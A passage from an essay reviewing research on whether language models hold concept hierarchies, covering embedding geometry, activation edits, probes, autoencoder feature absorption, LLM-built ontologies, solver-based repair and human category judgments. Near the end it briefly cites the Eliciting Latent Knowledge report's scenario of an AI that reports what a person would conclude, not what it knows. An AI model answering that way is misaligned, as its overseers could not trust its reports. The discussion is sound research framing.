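Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain where such similarity could come from. They assume that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often in text, and they confirm this, on average, in Wikipedia. If *R* is the number of times two words occur together divided by the number expected by chance, they measure the association as

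*M* = 2(*R* − 1) / (*R* + 1).

This value is 0 for pairs of words that appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 for pairs that appear together three times as often. Word2vec in effect fits word vectors so that their dot products match these values.

The hierarchy then appears in the directions along which the vectors vary most. In an invented example, the association is 1 between a word and itself, 0.4 between two animals or two plants, and 0.1 between an animal and a plant. Four patterns of values across the words, called eigenvectors, describe the whole arrangement, and the strength of each is its eigenvalue.

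| Pattern | bird | fish | flower | tree | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all words together | + | + | + | + | 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6 |
| animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 |
| bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| flower against tree | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The strongest pattern after the one that all the words share separates animals from plants, and the weaker patterns make finer distinctions. Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for any balanced binary tree in which association is positive and falls with distance. The calculation does not use is-a relations.

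They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched it much better than shuffled vectors did. They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors calculated only from the fitted rule linking distance to association. The steps from parent to child were again nearly orthogonal to the parent, though with more scatter than in Gemma. A language model therefore doesn't need a mechanism for hierarchies to produce this pattern.

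This is a strong objection to treating the geometry as proof of conceptual organisation, but it only concerns where the geometry comes from. A model could learn an arrangement from word counts and then use it to decide which rules apply to sparrows. Nava and Wyart's theory also covers only one fixed vector per word. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match with the predicted pattern was much weaker, though still better than chance. Those tests used isolated words such as "Animal" and only one layer per model, so a different prompt or layer might give a closer match.

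### Inside the layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the middle layers, and included names that take several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Their method assumes that a model gets from a child to its parent by a roughly linear calculation:

parent ≈ *W* × child + *b*,

where "child" is the activation for the child's name at one layer and "parent" is the activation for the parent's name at a later layer. They estimated *W* by measuring how small changes to the first activation affect the second, averaged over eight examples. Running the calculation backwards from a parent such as "Japan" gives a vector for "part of Japan" in the layer where the model processes the child. The method assigns each child to the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

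The researchers fitted a separate *W* for each level of each hierarchy and tested it on branches they hadn't used for fitting. For locations, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. They then tried to change the model's answer. To make it place Paris in Germany, for example, they subtracted the vector for "part of France" from the activations for "Paris", added the one for "part of Germany", and counted the edit as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". In each cell of the table, the first figure is the accuracy and the second is the success rate of these edits.

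| Model | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 63% | 69% / 14% | 92% / 69% | 96% / 75% | 90% / 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 65% | 53% / 12% | 88% / 64% | 96% / 52% | 75% / 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% / 55% | 62% / 19% | 92% / 46% | 98% / 52% | 81% / 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% / 55% | 58% / 12% | 85% / 25% | 90% / 46% | 80% / 12% |

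In both families, the smaller model did better on average in both accuracy and edits. Qwen3 14B could be read about as well as the other models on several subjects, but edits to it often failed. Sakata and colleagues suggest that it may not linearly store the information that drives its answers. Four models are too few to establish a trend with size, but these results don't support the idea that larger models have hierarchies that are easier to read or edit.

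The study provides little evidence about how a model's hierarchy differs from a reference graph, because Sakata and colleagues kept only pairs that the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. They also scored each step of a chain separately, so the accuracy doesn't measure whether the steps fit together. One chain they print for Llama 3.1 8B goes from the Chinese city of Leping to India and then to Eastern Asia, which doesn't contain India. Many of the relations also aren't is-a edges between concepts, since the locations use "part of" and the lowest level for people links individuals to occupations.

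Editing the activations gives better evidence than only reading them, and the researchers' vectors changed answers more often than two simpler kinds did in nearly every comparison. But the method itself partly explains this success. It calculates the "part of Germany" vector as the change to the earlier activation that should move the later one towards "Germany", so we would expect adding it to make the word "Germany" more probable. The edits' success also depended on the prompt. For Llama 3.2 3B, the success rate on locations rose from 62 to 83 percent when plain sentences replaced the multiple-choice format.

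A general is-a relation should work across subjects. When Sakata and colleagues fitted the calculation on one subject and applied it to another in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but edits rarely worked, and for some pairs of subjects they almost never did. So reading a category and controlling it seem to depend on partly different information. Sakata and colleagues still argue that the hierarchies have a common form. The subjects were closer to one another (1.88 on average) than to ordinary nouns from reviews and other texts (4.87) on a measure that compares the shapes of sets of points. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the points for the hierarchies were vectors from the fitted calculation, rescaled to length 1, while those for the nouns were activations taken directly from the model.

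### What probes invent and autoencoders hide

A linear probe on 2,048-dimensional activations usually has enough adjustable weights to separate 50 words from 50 others however we label them, so only its accuracy on words left out of training is evidence about the model. Even high accuracy on those words with WordNet labels shows only that someone who already has WordNet can recover its categories from the model. Labels such as "found in a kitchen" might work just as well, because kitchen words also occur together in text.

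*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in a model, includes a control set of random nouns that form no category. The control can show how high a method scores when there is no concept to find. In Gemma-3-27B, some real concepts scored lower than the random nouns. Either the methods missed these concepts, or the model doesn't arrange them in any of the ways the benchmark tests.

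To learn about the model's own hierarchy, researchers could train one probe on WordNet's labels and another on the model's answers, then compare the probes on words where the labels and answers differ. If a model consistently answers "no" when asked whether tomatoes are fruit, and its activations place "tomato" with the vegetables, the activations match the model's answers better than they match WordNet. If the activations place "tomato" with the fruit, they contain information that the model's answers don't reflect.

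Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but their training can hide the general concept in a hierarchy. They describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and training penalises them for using many features at once. In the two-dimensional example, "dog" is at (1, 1). An autoencoder could describe it with two features, "animal" (1, 0) and a step towards mammals (0, 1), or with a single "mammal" feature that points along (1, 1). The single feature incurs a smaller penalty. The "animal" feature would then be inactive for dogs and active only for other animals, although the activation for "dog" still has its full animal component.

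In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to some examples because a more specific feature has absorbed them. They demonstrated it with a feature for words that start with a certain letter, which failed to respond to some of those words. A researcher who found an "animal" feature that didn't respond to dogs might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't class dogs as animals, when the autoencoder caused the gap. Park and colleagues also expect autoencoders to have trouble separating "animal", "mammal" and "bird", because their vectors point in similar directions. They suggest looking for the differences between these vectors instead.

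### Turning a dog into a bird

To show that a model uses a hierarchy, researchers would have to edit its activations and see its answers about subconcepts change as the hierarchy predicts. Suppose they subtract the mammal vector from the activation for "dog" and add the bird vector. In the two-dimensional example, this moves "dog" from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and leaves its animal component unchanged. They then ask the model whether a dog is daxable, putting a different rule in the prompt each time.

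| Rule in the prompt | Answer before the edit | After the edit, if the model uses the hierarchy | After an edit that only makes the word "bird" more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every animal is daxable. | yes | yes | yes |
| Every mammal is daxable. | yes | no | yes |
| Every bird is daxable. | no | yes | no |

Because the answers are "yes" and "no", the edit can't succeed merely by making a category's name more likely, as it could when Sakata and colleagues changed Paris's country to Germany. The first row is a control for edits that just damage the activation. Random vectors of the same length would be a further control and should leave all three answers unchanged. Swapping activations between robins and orchids came close to this test, because it changed whether a new property carried over from a category. But the experiment didn't test whether rules about broader categories still applied.

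Such an edit changes one concept at a time. Editing a broader concept should also affect the concepts under it. Researchers could, for example, alter a model's weights so that dogs counted as birds. If the model classes poodles as mammals only because they are dogs, it would then begin to apply rules about birds to poodles. As when Powell and colleagues moved Labradors to another category, success would be stronger evidence for a hierarchy than failure would be against one, because the model may also have learned directly that poodles are mammals.

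As in the tests of inheritance, the predictions should come from the edges that the model accepts. If a model answers that surgeons are not medical specialists, an edit that adds the edge from "surgeon" to "medical specialist" should make it apply rules about specialists to surgeons and to pediatric surgeons, whom the edit did not target.

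## Can a model's own hierarchy be drawn without a reference graph?

To predict how a model will use its own hierarchy, researchers first need to know which links between concepts its answers support. Most have tested only concepts from WordNet or Wikidata. They could instead build a hierarchy from the model's answers alone and compare it with a reference graph afterwards. Errors in the graph would then not affect the hierarchy, which could include categories that the graph lacks.

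### Crawling for subconcepts

Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, start from one seed concept, such as "animals", and get everything else from GPT-3.5. Their program repeats these steps for each concept it finds:

1. It asks whether the concept has any generally accepted subcategories.
2. If the answer is "yes", it asks for a list. To find less obvious subconcepts, it requests only the first token of the list 100 times, keeps the tokens that come back often enough, and asks for a full list starting with each one.
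3. It asks for a short description of each new concept and includes the descriptions in later prompts.
4. It verifies each link with four questions: whether the new concept is really an individual instance, whether it is really a part of something, whether it belongs under the seed, and whether it belongs under the concept that led to it.
5. It searches the existing hierarchy for other parents and children of the new concept, so a concept can have several parents.

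The nine hierarchies ranged from 24 concepts for goats, which cost $0.11, to 1,385 for plants, which cost $12.45. Funk and colleagues had no reference hierarchies to compare them with, so they inspected them by hand and judged them quite reasonable. The animal and plant hierarchies looked more like everyday classifications than scientific ones. This suggests GPT-3.5 wasn't reciting a biological taxonomy, although everyday classifications are also common in its training text.

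The verification step also gives some evidence about stability. By the published counts, it rejected between 16 percent (music) and 61 percent (buildings) of the concepts the model had proposed. This resembles the generator-validator gap. But some of the rejected concepts were parts or instances, so the model may have misinterpreted the request rather than classified the same concept inconsistently.

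The finished hierarchies can't show that the model's answers are coherent, because the program enforces coherence as it builds them. GPT-3.5 answered yes when asked whether hospitals are healthcare facilities and whether healthcare facilities are commercial buildings, but no when asked whether hospitals are commercial buildings. Funk and colleagues impose transitivity because, they point out, a hierarchy without it would hardly be a hierarchy. When the program finds a new subconcept of healthcare facilities, it places it under commercial buildings without querying the model. If the model answers that a concept doesn't belong under some category, the program skips everything below that category. This saves a lot of money, but it leaves out many of the questions that could reveal a contradiction.

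### GPTKB

The largest project of this kind collects facts of every sort and adds a hierarchy at the end. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about every named thing in the answers, and so on for ten rounds. The result, GPTKB, holds 101 million statements about 2.9 million things. They also had the model state what each thing was an instance of, which produced 103,000 class names. Merging similar names reduced these to 4,715 classes.

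To arrange these unordered classes into a hierarchy, the researchers had the model write the top levels and rate how general each class was. A program inserted the classes from most general to most specific. At each level, the program prompted the model to choose which existing class the new one belonged under, and at the end of the branch the model could add intermediate classes. Because the program follows only one branch for each class, it gives "orthopedic pediatric surgeon" one place, even though the concept has two natural parents.

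Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged 64 percent of the edges correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, only about a quarter of three-edge chains would be entirely correct. When Llama could also choose among the parent's siblings, it considered the given parent the best option for 70 percent of edges. But these figures measure how well GPT-4o-mini's hierarchy agrees with Llama's judgment, not how coherent GPT-4o-mini is. They also can't separate the model's mistakes from those caused by the procedure, since one wrong choice near the top permanently puts a class in the wrong branch.

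Two later versions use stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for the facts and changed the method to give separate entries to things with the same name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
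|---|---|---|---|
| Main source model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Things described | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Classes after merging | 4,715 | about 32,000 | 66,523 |
| Cost of queries | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

The newer versions are more accurate about facts, but they add little about concept hierarchies. Version 1.5 lists over a million things under "person" and another 138,646 under "human", as if these were different classes. Version 2.0 handles such cases better. In a manual check of its classes, 87 percent of merges and 94 percent of splits were correct, but the check did not test whether one class is broader than another. Each class has an identifier, a label, a description and a list of aliases, but no field for a parent class.

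### Categories that shift between conversations

Crawlers work downwards from a seed, so they don't reveal much about the most general categories. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, looked for these categories in ChatGPT 3.5's answers. When they asked the model directly which categories it uses, it tended to recite ones from the philosophical literature that it didn't use elsewhere. So they asked indirect questions, such as how a monkey differs from a hammer, and followed up on the categories in the replies.

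The model's concept hierarchy has a core that stayed mostly the same when the questions were rephrased. The broadest category is "entity", which divides mainly into concrete and abstract entities. Concrete entities include objects and occurrences, and objects may be natural or artificial.

Other answers were inconsistent. Asked the same question in two conversations, ChatGPT called a shadow a concrete entity in one and denied it in the other. It only sometimes counted litter as an artifact. Within a single conversation, it said national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, then classified a flag as physical and not abstract.

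Köhler and Neuhaus attribute these reversals to chance in how the model generates text, and warn against reading an intention into them. Two of their observations suggest that chance may not fully explain the reversals. ChatGPT classified shadows as phenomena, and its answers about phenomena in general also switched between concrete and abstract, so the instability may start with the broader category and pass down to shadows. It called glaciers objects in some conversations and occurrences in others, but didn't switch within a conversation. If a model treated every concept this way, its answers would be consistent within each conversation but not across conversations. Researchers could test this by asking about several phenomena in each of many conversations and seeing whether the answers switch together.

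Köhler and Neuhaus define the ontology of a text as a theory of the categories the text is committed to. They allow the text to contradict itself, but the theory should conflict with as few of the text's sentences as possible. They don't claim to have found a conceptual scheme inside the model. They applied their definition by judgment, but a computer can apply much the same idea to yes/no answers.

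### Finding the least costly repair

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) developed the method for beliefs about plants and animals. They stored each of a model's answers with a weight based on the model's confidence, such as 0.9 for "a poodle is a dog". They also wrote weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A program called a MaxSAT solver then changed answers to minimize the total weight of overruled answers and broken rules. Separately, they reminded the model of related answers before asking it a new question. Together, these steps made the system's answers more consistent and more accurate.

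BeliefBank still depends on reference graphs, though. Its 2,612 rules, including the assumption that neighbouring categories in the hierarchy exclude each other, came from ConceptNet and WordNet. Kassner and colleagues also chose the rules' weights to maximise accuracy on a set of labelled facts. The solver therefore pushed the answers towards agreement with the graphs as well as with each other.

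*Language Models with Rationality* (2023) presents a successor, REFLEX, that also gets the connections between beliefs from the model. It works backwards from a question to collect statements that would support or undermine each possible answer, then uses a solver to reduce the contradictions among them. Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points with no loss of overall accuracy. Both systems deal with beliefs in general, and neither is designed to recover a concept hierarchy.

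For a hierarchy, the solver needs only two rules: the edges must be transitive, and no edge may appear together with its converse. (Researchers would first have to merge any terms that the model treats as synonyms.) Suppose a model answers each question in several wordings, giving *y*(A, B) "yes" answers and *n*(A, B) "no" answers. The cost of a hierarchy *H* is the number of answers it contradicts:

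cost(*H*) = sum of *n*(A, B) over edges in *H* + sum of *y*(A, B) over edges not in *H*.

The fitted hierarchy is the one with the lowest penalty. With four concepts, there are only 219 possible hierarchies, and a program can check them all. With ten, there are more than six trillion, so larger problems need a solver.

In an invented example, a model answers all twelve questions about four concepts in ten wordings each.

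| Question | "Yes" answers out of 10 | Reference graph | Fitted hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an orthopedic pediatric surgeon a pediatric surgeon? | 10 | yes | yes |
| Is a pediatric surgeon a surgeon? | 9 | yes | yes |
| Is an orthopedic pediatric surgeon a surgeon? | 9 | yes | yes |
| Is a surgeon a medical specialist? | 6 | yes | no |
| Is a pediatric surgeon a medical specialist? | 2 | yes | no |
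| Is an orthopedic pediatric surgeon a medical specialist? | 3 | yes | no |
| The six converses | 0 each | no | no |
| **Answers contradicted, out of 120** | | **21** | **13** |

The model's majority answers conflict: pediatric surgeons are surgeons, and surgeons are medical specialists, but pediatric surgeons are not medical specialists. The same problem arises for orthopedic pediatric surgeons. Accepting every majority answer would contradict only 11 individual answers, but it wouldn't produce a hierarchy.

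There are two obvious ways to remove both contradictions. The first is to reject "a surgeon is a medical specialist", which overrules six "yes" answers instead of four "no" answers and so raises the total number of overruled answers by 2, to 13. The second is to accept that both narrower kinds of surgeon are medical specialists, which overrules 10 more answers than following the majority does, for a total of 21. The first repair overrules the fewest answers of all 219 hierarchies. It brings the model into line with Model B, but it rejects the only one of the three answers about medical specialists that usually matched the reference graph. Someone who used Wikidata to repair the answers would have chosen the second repair and concluded that the model matched Wikidata.

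### Predicting answers left out of the fit

A fitted hierarchy matches the answers used to build it at least as well as the reference graph does, provided the graph obeys the same two rules. The graph is one of the candidates, so it can't win. A fair comparison needs answers that the solver hasn't seen:

1. Choose some pairs of concepts at random and set aside every wording of the questions about them.
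2. Fit a hierarchy to the remaining answers.
3. Use it to predict the answers set aside, wherever it settles them.
4. Compare its score with the reference graph's score on the same questions.

Suppose we leave out the question of whether a pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist and fit the hierarchy to the other answers in the example. The fitted hierarchy still separates surgeons from medical specialists, and it has no edge from "orthopedic pediatric surgeon" to "medical specialist". That edge would follow if pediatric surgeons were medical specialists, so the hierarchy predicts "no". Eight of the ten answers match this prediction, and two match the graph's "yes".

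The graph matches more answers on whether a surgeon is a medical specialist. Its "yes" matches six, while the fitted hierarchy again predicts "no", which matches four. When we set aside each of the twelve questions in turn, the fitted hierarchy and the graph make different definite predictions only on these two. The fitted hierarchy matches 12 of the 20 answers to them, and the graph matches 8. Both predict the same answer on six other questions, and on the last four the rest of the hierarchy leaves the answer open. For instance, nothing else in the example implies that an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is a pediatric surgeon.

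Even with far more data, a result like this would not be enough. Always predicting "no" would also match 12 of those 20 answers. The fitted hierarchy has to beat simple rules like this one, and ideally it would also correctly predict some edges that the graph lacks. If it beat both the graph and the simple rules, we would have good evidence that the model's answers differ consistently from the graph, including on new questions. If the graph did better, the solver might have fitted noise, or the model might have learned many of the graph's edges but answer erratically. We would learn little from a tie, because the fit would be the same whether the model had memorised the graph's edges or organised the same concepts for itself.

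None of the projects above ran this test on a concept hierarchy, and perhaps nobody has, so it is only a proposal. It looks feasible, since a hundred concepts give 9,900 ordered pairs, or 49,500 questions if each pair is worded five ways, and the 2025 IBM study used more than 30,000.

### Does the hierarchy belong to the solver?

A solver will return a hierarchy for any set of answers, including random ones, so the hierarchy's coherence is not evidence about the model. Kassner and colleagues accordingly attribute the improved beliefs to the whole system, of which the language model is just one part. Similarly, the gain in consistency from REFLEX shows what a model can do with a solver attached.

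I think this objection defeats any argument from the repaired hierarchy alone, but not the argument from prediction. If the solver had invented the order, the order wouldn't help to predict answers that the solver never saw. Dennett's account of real patterns also supports using prediction as the standard. Researchers could also shuffle each model's answers among the questions, keeping the number of "yes" answers the same, and run the solver again. The hierarchy fitted to the real answers should contradict far fewer answers than the hierarchy fitted to the shuffled ones.

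Two hierarchies can also tie. If the model in the example had said "yes" to the surgeon question in all ten wordings, dropping that edge would have given a penalty 10 higher than that of the majority answers, the same as accepting the two narrower edges. Reporting only one of the hierarchies would hide the tie. Publishing the raw answers next to the fitted result would let readers see how much the solver had changed. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) offers something similar for named things on its website, where readers can open the prompt and the candidates behind each decision to merge two names.

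### Seeds and prompts

The choice of seed seems to matter less than one might expect. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls about ancient Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini. They measured the overlap between two runs as the number of names in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.33 whether all ten runs started from Hammurabi or each started from a different seed. Even when the crawls were identical and the randomness setting was zero, most names appeared in only one of the two runs. Some of the differences were only in spelling or phrasing, and about 58 percent of the names had a very close match in the other run. For runs in different languages, the share of close matches fell to 28 percent after translation into English, though translation errors account for some of the drop.

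These crawls collected facts about named things rather than is-a edges, so the figures may not apply to hierarchies. They are still a reason to combine several crawls. Giordano and Razniewski kept the statements that appeared in at least three of ten runs.

They didn't vary the wording of the prompts, which could matter more. Funk and colleagues tried several terms for the is-a relation and settled on "subcategory" because it gave the most convincing results, so their own idea of a good hierarchy influenced what they found. Their cutoff for rare answers also changed the hierarchy. With a cutoff of 20 out of 100, "show goats" had no subconcepts. At 10 it gained some, such as "Nigerian Dwarf show goats", and at 5 the hierarchy also included "coat color/pattern", which isn't a kind of goat.

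Drawing a model's hierarchy without a reference graph also doesn't remove that graph from the model's training data. When Hu and colleagues prompted a Llama model to state what the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever is an instance of, the output was "Q5", Wikidata's code for humans.

### Translating a model's categories into ours

Funk and colleagues asked for "generally accepted" subcategories and whether one concept is "typically understood" as a kind of another. A model could answer such questions by predicting what people would say, even if it used different categories for other purposes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu discuss a general version of this problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show, and ask how to train it to answer questions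 truthfully when it may represent the world in categories unlike ours. Training could produce a translator that reports what the AI knows in our terms, or a simulator that reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage. Both give the same answers in every case that people can check, so those cases can't show which one the training has produced.

A hierarchy fitted to a model's yes/no answers may describe the model's predictions about human usage rather than its own categories. Researchers could test whether the same categories guide other tasks by using the hierarchy to predict how the model applies new rules, such as "every medical specialist is daxable". But every question in such a test uses our words. If a model sorts cases by a category we have no name for, no crawler will list it, and researchers would have to look for it in the activations or in how the model treats individual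 cases.

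## How much inconsistency is compatible with having a hierarchy?

A hierarchy fitted to a model's answers will usually contradict some of them, as in the surgeon example. If it contradicts too many, we should not say the model has that hierarchy, but nobody has established how many is too many. Human results are a useful guide, because people have concepts if anything does, and psychologists have measured how often people contradict themselves about categories.

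### Is Big Ben furniture?

Someone can accept that Big Ben is a clock and that clocks are furniture, and still deny that Big Ben is furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for such judgments. In his first experiment, 20 students rated whether each of 80 objects belonged to a narrower category, for example whether a car seat is a chair. They then rated whether each object and each narrower category was furniture. The second experiment used 22 students and eight broad categories, including machines, tools and sports.

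The table covers only cases in which a student accepted that the narrower category belonged to the broader one. The last column shows the conditional violation rate, a measure Li and colleagues proposed for models, calculated here from Hampton's counts.

| Experiment | Cases | Student puts object in narrower category | Same student denies it is in broader category | Share of all cases | Conditional violation rate |
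|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,279 | 848 | 287 | 22% | 34% |
| 2 | 2,401 | 1,398 | 509 | 21% | 36% |

The students denied the conclusion about a third of the time when they had accepted both premises. This rate is a poor guide to how often people do so in everyday life, because Hampton chose the objects by hand so that about a quarter of all cases would follow this pattern. But the students didn't seem to mind the conflict. In the second experiment, they rated the narrower categories again after judging all the counterexamples, and were just as willing as before to call clocks furniture.

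These answers were mostly about the same objects, so random error can't explain most of them. Of the 15 students who counted clocks as furniture, 14 said that Big Ben was a clock but not furniture. Ambiguity explains some of the results, since a car headlight may be a "lamp" only in a different sense of the word. If so, students who kept to one sense should have said that the headlight was neither a lamp nor furniture. Hampton checked this on 44 objects the students disagreed about. Among the answers that respected transitivity, about half put the object in both categories, so he concluded that ambiguity could account for no more than about half of these objects.

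Hampton's explanation is that people read "a clock is furniture" as a claim about typical clocks. On that reading, the students didn't contradict themselves. Hampton expected most of them to say "no" if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. Sloman's results with robins and penguins also fit this explanation.

So it would be unreasonable to demand perfect transitivity from a model when the questions leave out "every". When they include it, the demand is fair, and a model can meet it either by accepting that Big Ben is furniture or by withdrawing the claim that every clock is furniture. A model that keeps that claim but denies that Big Ben is furniture contradicts itself, even if its answers resemble people's. The IBM researchers told their models to apply the strict "every" reading, but there seems to be no human score on their clusters to compare with the models' 10 percent.

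### Borderline cases and changes of context

People also change their answers to the same question. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 Princeton students judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two sessions. The students were consistent about typical members (chairs as furniture) and unrelated things (cucumbers as furniture), but often changed their minds about cases in between (bookends as furniture). According to the textbook section *Nature of Categories*, people changed their answers about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time.

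If a student's two answers about an item were independent, a 22 percent chance of a change would mean the student gave the more common answer about 87 percent of the time, because 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 is roughly 0.22. Those answers are far from random, but the student would still give mixed answers on a four-question test about 43 percent of the time.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these data to test an explanation of where the changes occur. In his model, a person compares an item with an idealised member of the category and answers "yes" if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A simple version adds some random variation to the comparison:

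*P*(yes) = Φ((*s* − *t*)/σ),

where *s* is the item's average similarity, *t* is the threshold, σ is the standard deviation of the random variation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An item two standard deviations above the threshold gets a "yes" 98 percent of the time, so two answers about it will differ only about 4 percent of the time. For an item exactly at the threshold, they will differ half the time. Hampton found a strong relation of this general kind between how typical an item was and how often people included it. There were exceptions, though, for example where an item's appearance differed from its underlying nature.

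Context can also change people's answers. Someone may count a television as furniture when planning the look of a living room but not when working out how many electrical outlets the room needs. In 1984 the psychologists Lawrence Barsalou and Daniel Sewell found that American undergraduates gave different typicality ratings to members of a category when they took different points of view, such as a French person's or a business person's. Typicality isn't membership, so this doesn't show that people rearrange their hierarchies, but on a threshold model such shifts would change the answers about borderline members.

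People are more consistent with themselves than with one another. In 1984, Francis Bellezza had people list members of categories twice, a week apart. Consistency was 0.69 within a person and 0.44 between people. The same comparison seems right for testing whether a model has its own concepts. If it does, its answers should resemble one another more than they resemble those of another source, whether a person, another model or Wikidata.

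The human results also suggest checking which items a model is inconsistent about, not only how often it is inconsistent. If its answers vary on whether bookends are furniture but never on whether chairs are, its category has a vague boundary. If they vary equally on both, the model differs from people in a way that a vague boundary can't explain. But human inconsistency can't account for all inconsistency in models, since results from groups of people on two of the tasks that Suresh and colleagues used shared 96 percent of their variation.

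### Do people store a tree?

One could object that people must have a stored hierarchy, and that their odd answers come from how they consult it. In the late 1960s, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that memory stores each property at the highest concept it applies to, so confirming that canaries breathe requires following links from "canary" to "bird" to "animal". Answers that require more links should then take longer, but later experiments found this effect only sometimes. Familiar facts complicate such tests, because a person may have learned directly that whales are mammals.

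In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic avoided this problem by teaching people new material. In three experiments, volunteers learned a hierarchy from the features of coloured shapes, from nested categories of invented bugs, or as a tree of new categories. Their response times didn't fit the prediction that they would follow links one at a time. The predicted pattern appeared only in the fourth experiment, where people learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and draw inferences through it, but find this hard and avoid it when they can.

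They don't think people lack the ability to use is-a edges in ordinary life. If a friend gets a new kind of dog called a muffelet, you can infer that it has four legs and breathes. You know no features of muffelets, so you must be using what you know about dogs. A person can therefore use an is-a edge when nothing else is available and rely on familiar features the rest of the time. If a model did the same, it would be wrong to conclude that it has no hierarchy merely because similarity affects its answers.

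### Slips and unsettled answers

A model with a complete hierarchy could still give mixed answers by making occasional mistakes. Suppose it has a settled answer about every edge but gives the opposite answer with probability *p* each time, independently. Four questions about one edge will then produce a mixture of "yes" and "no" with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − *p*⁴.

The (1 − *p*)⁴ term is the chance of no slips, and *p*⁴ is the chance that all four answers are slips and therefore agree. A slip rate of 2.6 percent makes 10 percent of clusters mixed, the share found in the 2025 IBM study.

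The same 10 percent could have a very different cause. Suppose the model never slips, but has no settled answer about some edges and in effect tosses a coin. Four coin tosses come out mixed 87.5 percent of the time, so the model would need to lack a settled answer about 11.4 percent of edges. (If the unrelated pairs in the benchmark never produce mixed answers, the remaining clusters are mixed about 20 percent of the time, and the two estimates rise to 5.4 and 23 percent.)

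A model may have the whole hierarchy but occasionally answer wrongly, or it may have gaps in the hierarchy and guess at random there. We can distinguish these two causes by the pattern of answers, but not by the total. The table includes a third possible cause, in which the model always answers one of the four wordings differently, perhaps because it reads that wording in another sense. Each cause on its own would produce 10 percent mixed clusters.

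| Cause | Mixed clusters that split two against two | Chance that a mixed cluster is mixed again when repeated | Ten samples of each wording for an affected edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% slips on every edge | 4% | 10% | about 1 unusual answer in 40 |
| no settled answer on 11.4% of edges | 43% | 87.5% | about 20 "yes" and 20 "no", in every wording |
| one wording read differently on 10% of edges | 0% | 100% | 10 unusual answers in 40, all to one wording |

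The second column needs no new questions, because anyone with the original answers to the IBM clusters could count the even splits. Slips rarely produce an even split, since two of the four answers would have to be slips. Real data would probably show a mixture of causes, and a language model might lean 70 to 30 on an edge instead of 50 to 50. The counts would therefore have to be fitted to a statistical model that allows for both.

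Repeated sampling only helps if the answers can vary. With the randomness setting at zero, a model will usually return the same answer every time, so a nearly even choice between "yes" and "no" will look like a firm reaction to the wording. Researchers should read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, instead of sampling, where they have access to them. A 97 percent "yes" and a 51 percent "yes" produce the same output at that setting, but only the first is good evidence of a settled answer.

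In the IBM study's music domain, nearly half of the disagreements with Wikidata concerned just 100 edges. This is some evidence against the models slipping at the same rate on every edge, since the disagreements would then be more evenly spread. But mistakes in Wikidata and ambiguous genre names would also concentrate disagreements on a few edges, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models lacked settled answers.

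The slip model also shows why perfect consistency is the wrong standard. A chain of ten concepts has 90 ordered pairs to ask about. A model with a flawless hierarchy and a 2.6 percent slip rate would get through all 90 without a slip only about 9 percent of the time. If we asked each question five times and took the majority answer, that would rise to about 98 percent. Majority voting wouldn't help with unsettled edges, where each answer is a coin toss and the majority is just as random. But a model with no settled answer on 11 percent of its edges would still have a hierarchy covering the rest, just as a person may know furniture well and have no view on whether bookends count as furniture.

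### Variation without contradiction

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers too often treat any variation in a model's answers as incoherence. A coherent model's answers may vary because a question is ambiguous, or because the model is indifferent between the options and has to pick one. The paper describes earlier work in which models had to choose between saving people from different countries. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

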